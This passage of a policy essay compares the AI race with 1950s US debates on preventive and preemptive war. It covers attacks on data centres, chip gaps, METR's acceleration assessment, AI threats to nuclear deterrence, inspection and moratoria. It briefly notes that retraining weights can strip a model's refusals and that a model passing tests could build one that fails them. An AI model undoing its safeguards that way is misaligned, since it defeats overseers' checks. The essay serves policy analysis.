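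If governments hold back from attacking early, the most likely reason is that they do not take the prospect of superintelligence seriously. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race would expose the United States to defeat by a rival, war, and loss of control over AI. They are rather cautious about the risk of war, since superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility and they expect policymakers with no experience of it to dismiss it as science fiction.

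Chinese leaders may be especially hard to convince. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does in Silicon Valley. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

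Mazarr thinks they are right. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, in some fields long before others, with years between a discovery and a working weapon. No single moment would then give one country the power to disarm another, so a preventive attack would have no purpose. The danger is that leaders may come to believe otherwise, correctly or not. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's systems were evidently going through an *intelligence explosion*, meaning that AI was improving AI at an ever faster rate. Leaders who had been skeptical for years might then change their minds within weeks.

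The threat of nuclear retaliation is a stronger restraint. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that a government might do so again to avoid permanent defeat. Much depends on whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon, who contributed to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could thwart such attempts and would be hard for even a superintelligence to overcome. If Chinese leaders agreed with Fearon, they could let the United States win the race and still be safe from attack. Otherwise, they would have a motive to act early,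 while their own missiles could still discourage American retaliation.

An attack also has to work. Iran showed in March 2026 that data centres are easy to damage. According to the Lowy Institute, Iranian drones forced three offline, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, and reportedly disrupted banking and business software across the region. But Iran was already at war, and neither target country has nuclear weapons. Taking three sites offline temporarily is also far short of stopping a superpower's AI programme.

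Suppose an American project is six months from superintelligence and its speed is proportional to its computing power. If China destroyed half of the project's computers, the six months would become twelve. Destroying 90 percent would stretch them to five years, if the United States replaced nothing in the meantime. By this crude calculation, an attacker would need to destroy nearly all the computers for a long delay, as SAC would have needed to destroy nearly all the Soviet medium bombers in 1955. RAND's proposal for "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", which Clark quotes, would make that harder, but it would help less if the final stages of training had to take place at one enormous site.

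If an AI race does contribute to a war, it will perhaps do so indirectly, by making the old quarrel over Taiwan more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from the island, which China claims, and that an AI race would raise the chance of a crisis there becoming a war. Taiwan's chip plants are also a more tempting target than data centres in Texas or Tennessee, because attacking them would not mean attacking American territory. But destroying the plants would not affect chips already installed. LeMay objected to bombing refineries for the same reason, since it would not stop Soviet bombers that were ready to fly. A state that feared superintelligence within months would therefore gain little from destroying the plants, while one that feared falling behind over a decade might gain a good deal.

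### How fast the window is moving

Kenney could at least count bombs and aircraft, though his counts were inaccurate. In AI, chips are easiest to count, but a country's chip supply is an uncertain guide to how good its models are.

China is adding computing power. In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The group expects the site to reach the equivalent of about 141,000 in early 2028.

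Huawei struggles to make enough good chips. Epoch AI compares Huawei's and Nvidia's supplies of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and how much computing each company gets from a gigabyte of it. It then multiplies the two ratios to get the overall gap.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73 times | 11 times |
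| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | nearly 3 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power produced | about 200 times | about 100 times |

Huawei is catching up quickly in memory but falling behind in chip design, so the total gap only halves. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. The table exaggerates China's weakness, because Chinese companies use chips from other makers, including Nvidia.

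A country can be far behind in chips without being equally far behind in models, because training one excellent model takes only part of a leading country's chips. The rest of the computing power goes to experiments and to running models for customers, neither of which is measured by testing one model. Catching up also takes fewer resources than leading, because a company that is behind can read published research, avoid its rivals' failed experiments and train its model partly on a stronger model's answers, a method known as *distillation*.

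Comparing finished models also has problems. A company may keep its strongest model to itself, and a lead measured in months is hard to interpret because the amount of progress made in a month varies. A three-month lead would make the leader about 19 percent more capable if AI capability doubled every year, but eight times as capable if it doubled every month.

Whether the current gap in models or the gap in chips matters more depends on how AI research develops. If people keep doing most of the research and ideas keep spreading, China can probably stay close behind with far fewer chips. If AI systems take over the research, a country with ten times the computing power can run roughly ten times as many researchers, and its lead in chips could become a lead in models. The gap in chips is therefore a better guide than the current gap in models to where the race could go in an intelligence explosion.

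Each government could therefore find reasons for calm or alarm in the same evidence. Competitive Chinese models could persuade China's leaders that they were still in the race, which is their strongest reason not to attack, but the shortage of chips could persuade them that they would lose it later. In Washington, strong Chinese models would make the American lead look temporary, while China's chip shortage would make it look lasting. So far, according to Mazarr, neither side seems to expect a sudden and decisive shift, and without that expectation the case for a preventive attack is weak for both governments.

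Washington can also influence how fast China catches up in AI, whereas Kenney could do nothing about how fast Soviet reactors made plutonium. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An American president could tighten export rules to slow China down, or relax them to avoid driving it to desperation.

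## Whether an AI rivalry could move from prevention to preemption

An attack meant to stop a rival from building superintelligence would be preventive, like the war Kenney called for. But in the 1950s, calls for an early war gave way to SAC's plans to strike on warning, and an AI rivalry could also move from prevention to preemption if the conditions behind that shift returned.

Four conditions mattered in the US shift from prevention to preemption. The Soviet Union was gaining the means to do the United States grave harm. Strategic Air Command's bombers were easy to destroy on the ground. Striking Soviet airfields first seemed likely to limit the damage from a Soviet attack. And commanders thought they might learn of an attack before it began. Without such warning, a government can strike first only because it predicts an attack, which is preventive war.

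AI could bring these conditions back in two settings. One is an attack on another country's AI project, meaning its data centres, their power supply or the software inside them. The other is a crisis between nuclear powers over something else, such as Taiwan, in which AI has made missiles or computer networks easier to attack, or has left leaders less time to decide.

| Condition | SAC in the mid-1950s | Attack on an AI project | Nuclear or cyber crisis |
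|---|---|---|---|
| The rival can do grave harm | Yes, with about 200 bombs by 1955 | Not until it finishes the system and turns it into military power | Yes, with the nuclear weapons it already has |
| One's own forces are vulnerable | Yes, most bombers stood in the open | Only if the finished system could defeat submarines and mobile missiles | Not very, but AI might change this |
| Striking first limits the damage | Somewhat, though less than LeMay hoped | It would delay the project, perhaps briefly | Very little, unless AI helps to find hidden weapons |
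| Warning seems obtainable | Commanders thought so | Of progress, perhaps, but there is no attack to detect | Yes, though AI could make it less reliable |

### What "imminent" would mean

People who discuss attacks on AI projects usually focus on the completion of a system, and they disagree about which step towards completion should count as the warning sign.

A training run is the easiest trigger for preemption to imagine. It uses many chips for weeks or months, and a foreign government might learn that one had begun. But AI companies train models all the time, mostly to sell them, and even the developer has to test a new model to find out what it can do. Bombing a data centre because of a training run would therefore be preventive, like bombing a Soviet reactor in 1950 because its plutonium might go into a bomb.

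Automated research, in which AI does much of the work of improving AI, has no clear starting point. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for it, roughly a doubling in the speed of progress because of AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reported that the company told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thought it probably already had. On 10 November the company, which has the best data, said that it had met the threshold, but it based this partly on what it expected from future models. Faster research, like faster Soviet bomb production, also would not by itself show that an attack was imminent.

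Deploying AI in weapons comes closer to an attack, but a navy that puts AI into its submarine-hunting drones has still only gained a capability, as SAC did whenever a new wing of B-47s entered service. If all the drones left port during a crisis and began following the other side's missile submarines, that would be the kind of strategic warning LeMay wanted.

Completing a system is not an attack, because several things have to happen in between. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list what an adversary of the United States might doubt: that AI can give any country a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use it to threaten the adversary's survival. If Chinese leaders gave each step an even chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, the chance of the outcome they feared would be

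0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent

To reach 50 percent, the threshold for preemption in the earlier example, they would have to think each step about 79 percent likely. A 12.5 percent chance might still be enough to justify an act of sabotage with little downside. But the argument for it would rest, like Kenney's, on multiplying a forecast probability by the size of the loss, rather than on a report that crews were loading bombs.

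Someone who favours attacking early could answer that superintelligence might leave no later chance to do so. SAC could in principle have hit Soviet bombers on the night their crews loaded them, whereas a state facing a finished superintelligence might find its missiles useless before it noticed any preparations. On this view, the last moment when an attack would still work should count as the moment of imminence. The argument has some force, since the usual reason to wait is that better evidence will arrive, and here it might arrive too late. But the deadline shows only when a state's own opportunity ends, not whether its rival means to attack. Kenney's case for prevention had a deadline too, and much of what people in this debate call preemption is prevention with a short deadline.

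Inconsistent terms make the distinction between prevention and preemption harder to see. Patell and Guest define a first strike as a preemptive attack that prevents or limits retaliation, but an American government using its lead to crush a rival might not expect any attack from it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses "preemption" for a situation in which both countries race to build superintelligence and neither attacks the other.

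An attack on a data centre could be preemptive only if a country was known to run its cyberattacks or missile defence from there, and other evidence pointed to an attack by that country within hours. The data centre would then be a target for the same reason as a bomber base, and the AI project would already be part of the country's armed forces.

### Whether outsiders could see the moment coming

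Even a preventive attack depends on knowing roughly how much time is left. The most detailed public evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

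METR had far better access to Anthropic than any foreign government could expect without spies. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. They reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life".

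Even after its assessment, METR would not have been surprised if the true pace was 1.3 times the old one, or 3 times. If a rival believed that an American project was 24 months from superintelligence at the old pace, it would expect the project to take about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace, 12 at twice the pace, and 8 at three times. If the acceleration also compounded, the project would finish sooner still. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, wrote that a naive extrapolation would then put superintelligence less than a year away. A government planning an attack would need to know which of these timelines was right, and it could not learn that from METR's assessment.

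Outsiders also cannot check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. But facts that would help a Chinese company catch up would often also help a Chinese intelligence officer judge how much time was left, so it is hard to withhold them from only one of them.

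Released products were a poor guide to the pace of AI progress. Figures for unreleased models rule out the view that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue for it. Official statements were not much better. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In a private version, which METR read, the company also gave a central estimate just below two, but allowed that the true figure could be higher. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed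 the early-warning threshold.

A foreign government that stole the full assessment would have gained less than it might hope. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

A month later, on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a dangerous capability that outsiders had not seen. In a joint statement with OpenAI, it announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers had found them "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected methods, and they are withholding their techniques and the exact dates of discovery.

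The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, took this as a strong sign that a general collapse of cryptography is not close. But a Chinese officer responsible for military communications would want to know whether his own links use the affected methods and how long the American government has known about the weaknesses, and the companies' statement does not include either fact.

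The discovery also came from routine testing, before any release and without a public milestone, so someone watching for the completion of a superintelligence would have missed it.

In other ways the episode is reassuring. Two companies found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that a monopoly on such discoveries would not last long. The US government's newer encryption standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses, and both companies plan to move their systems to them in the first half of 2027. A country can therefore remove the weaknesses from its own systems without attacking anyone. Until it does, a rival that knows about them has an advantage, and a country that suspects this has reason to be nervous, as SAC's generals were before their bombers went on standing alert.

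### When AI threatens nuclear forces

A nuclear crisis meets the first condition from the start, because the rival already has its weapons. AI might change how well those weapons can survive an attack and how long leaders have to decide.

A country might use AI to attack a rival's second-strike force as well as to find its submarines and missiles. *Against racing to AGI* warns that autonomous weapons could attack nuclear forces and their command systems, perhaps too quickly for the victim to respond. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming first strike possible again. A war between great powers that began with such a strike could be over within hours.

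Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises Edward Geist's view that AI will help deception more than detection, making it a "fog of war machine". Decoys, false signals and faked data would then keep nuclear forces hidden, and deterrence would hold.

The defender has the easier job, because an attacker has to find nearly everything. If a country had ten missile submarines at sea and its enemy had a 90 percent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all ten would be

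0.9^10 ≈ 35 percent

A single surviving submarine like the *George Washington* would still have 16 missiles. If the chance of finding each submarine were 99 percent, the chance of finding all ten would rise to about 90 percent. This calculation assumes that the searches are independent, which may be wrong. A breakthrough in detection might reveal the whole fleet at once, but an attacker would have to trust it without having tried it in a war.

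For this reason, AI seems more likely to make states fear a disarming strike than to make one dependable. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to fire in a crisis. A commentary published by LawAI predicts that if advanced AI does threaten nuclear deterrence, countries will adopt high-risk strategies to keep their ability to threaten a nuclear strike. They could, for example, launch missiles on warning or let local commanders fire without orders from the capital. Either would strengthen the feedback of fear by giving the rival more reason to strike early.

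AI could also shorten the time for a decision, and a lost hour matters most when a single further check could settle whether an alarm is real. Suppose that during a crisis the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000. A warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of other days. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is

(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9 percent

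If a second system, equally good and fully independent, also raises the alarm, the chance rises to about 91 percent. If it doesn't, the chance drops back to about 0.1 percent. A president who has time to consult the second system will usually learn that nothing is happening, but one who has to decide before it reports must act on the 9 percent estimate. If the same AI model interprets the data from both systems, they may make the same mistake, so the second alarm is much weaker evidence than it appears.

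An article in Foreign Affairs argues that people must keep control of nuclear early warning because language models sometimes find patterns that are not there and an adversary can deceive them with false data. Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep people in charge, since the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch, and a weaker state that was losing ground might want something similar. They allow that AI might also make decisions more rational.

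Governments could also be tempted to automate to deter an attack more effectively. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of AI models' choices in simulated nuclear crises, cites experiments in which automation may have made nuclear threats more believable because people had less control. Having less control would also give governments less chance to stop a mistake.

Cyberattacks can begin long before a crisis. Rendall and colleagues note that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its systems. It would be too confident at first. If it then found the intruder's software in its command network, it would have to work out whether this was ordinary spying or the start of an attack. The discovery would be about as ambiguous as a report of unusual activity at a Soviet airfield, and the country might have less time to investigate. Such intrusions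 already occur outside the nuclear field. American agencies have accused Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese government, of breaking into American infrastructure systems so that it could disrupt them in a conflict.

An AI rivalry could plausibly move from prevention to preemption, but the targets would probably change. In the 1950s, both strategies meant striking the same Soviet airfields. With AI, a preventive strike would target data centres, while a preemptive strike would mostly target missiles, submarines and the networks used to command them.

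### Protecting forces and computers

In the 1950s and 1960s, SAC's alert and then missile submarines made it safer to wait. The nearest counterpart today is protecting nuclear command systems, since surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order their launch. Separate communication links, new encryption and independent warning sensors would make a country's forces less vulnerable and reduce what its enemy could gain by striking first.

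Protection of this kind is hard to demonstrate, because showing an enemy how the system works may also reveal how to break it. The Modern War Institute at West Point expects AI to become more closely integrated with nuclear command and communications, which would give attackers new ways to break into those systems. A government might also protect its ability to retaliate by giving more officers the authority to launch, but this would make an accidental war more likely.

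Dispersing computing reduces the damage a strike could do to an AI project but, like sheltering data centres, does nothing to calm the rival's fear. It also makes inspection harder, because a rival that could have watched a few enormous data centres would have to find hundreds of small sites, and could not be sure it had found them all.

### What inspectors would have to show

Inspection could give each side earlier warning of a dangerous system, and could also show that a feared project was harmless. Patell and Guest distinguish two claims that a rival would want to check: that the systems it knows about cannot, or will not, help to overpower it, and that there are no secret systems. Checking for secret systems could mean tracking much of the computing power in the United States, which is more intrusive than counting bombers on a runway.

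Even if an inspection succeeds, its findings might soon be out of date. Someone with access to a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply retrain it to comply with requests it used to refuse. A system that passed every test could help build a successor that would fail them. A model used only for peaceful science might invent something with military uses.

Controls built into the chips might help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes two assurances that such controls could support. A state could guarantee that its AI work would not much alter the balance of power, or only that it would not undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, even if the balance shifted. The second guarantee would restrict the leading country less and address more directly the fear that leads to a first strike. But the hardware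 may take several years to develop, and inspectors would still have to know which scientific results threaten submarines.

### Promises of restraint

Patell and Guest consider what the United States could do if it expected to have an overwhelming lead anyway. It could promise not to use that lead to threaten other countries' survival, and take steps to make the promise believable. This would make the rival think it less likely that American power would lead to an attack, without reducing that power.

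The trouble is that the promise has to hold after the balance has changed. In their model, the United States makes its promise, the rival decides whether to attack, and if it does not, the United States gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. An aggressive American government would keep its word only if

m ≥ V

where m is the cost of breaking the promise and V is the gain from dominating the rival. If dominance were worth 100 to that government and a ruined reputation cost it 20, it would break the promise. Chinese leaders can work this out beforehand. Spending money now to look peaceful does not help, because an aggressive government would spend it too. Such a government has even more to gain from avoiding an attack while it is still vulnerable.

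American intentions could also change with a new president or with success. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem. Eisenhower's assurances had the same weakness, since they could not bind his successors.

Some of their suggestions are ordinary political measures. Congress could insist on being consulted before any use of force against a foreign state, and the Pentagon could adopt a policy against first strikes with AI-derived weapons. That would go further than Eisenhower was willing to in 1953, when he preferred not to rule out force against the Soviet bloc. Such measures raise m a little. They could also backfire, because a rival might infer from new rules for AI weapons that the weapons were nearly ready.

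More speculative measures might raise m a great deal or remove the choice altogether. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But a superintelligent military might seize the chips first, or the United States might have grown so rich that it no longer cared about losing them. Engineers could also build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. These weapons would have to detect an attack reliably, which would give both sides a reason to learn how to fool them. Limits on where a weapon can fly are easier to build and check, because the weapon only has to detect its own location.

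Patell and Guest think it would be very hard to fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which a rival is unsure and needs only to become somewhat less afraid. In the earlier example, if the United States halved the chance that it would use its lead to threaten China, the overall danger would fall from 12.5 percent to about 6 percent. That could be enough to make a risky attack look foolish, but perhaps not one that carried little risk.

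### Slowing down

The pacing proposals of late 2026 would change how fast a rival gains the means to do harm. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he outlined a law requiring outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

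A wait of that length would leave time for about one examination like METR's, which took eleven weeks at a single company. It would give outsiders better warning only if they could see the results, and most of METR's best evidence stayed secret. An American law would not bind Chinese companies, so it would narrow the American lead. That should calm Beijing but might alarm people in Washington who see the lead as an advantage that will not last. A waiting period with a fixed end also carries some danger, because a frightened rival might decide it had to act before the period ended.

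Roussel and colleagues study a full moratorium on superintelligence by both countries. They assume that racing brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys, and ask when each country would choose to stop out of self-interest. Both would stop if they thought losing control of AI was bad enough compared with the benefits of winning. Stopping also becomes more attractive if they doubt that superintelligence is possible or if the winner would gain less.

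In their model, the pressure to race is greatest when the two countries are nearly level, because speeding up slightly could then decide the outcome. This complicates Mazarr's advice that the United States and China should stay nearly level. Doing so gives neither side much reason for a preventive attack, but it may lead both to cut corners on safety unless they have also agreed to slow down.

Roussel and colleagues think that fear of losing control is growing, which would make a moratorium more likely to last. Their evidence includes open letters by scientists and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A moratorium would require the leaders of both countries to share this fear, and American opinion is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would accept.
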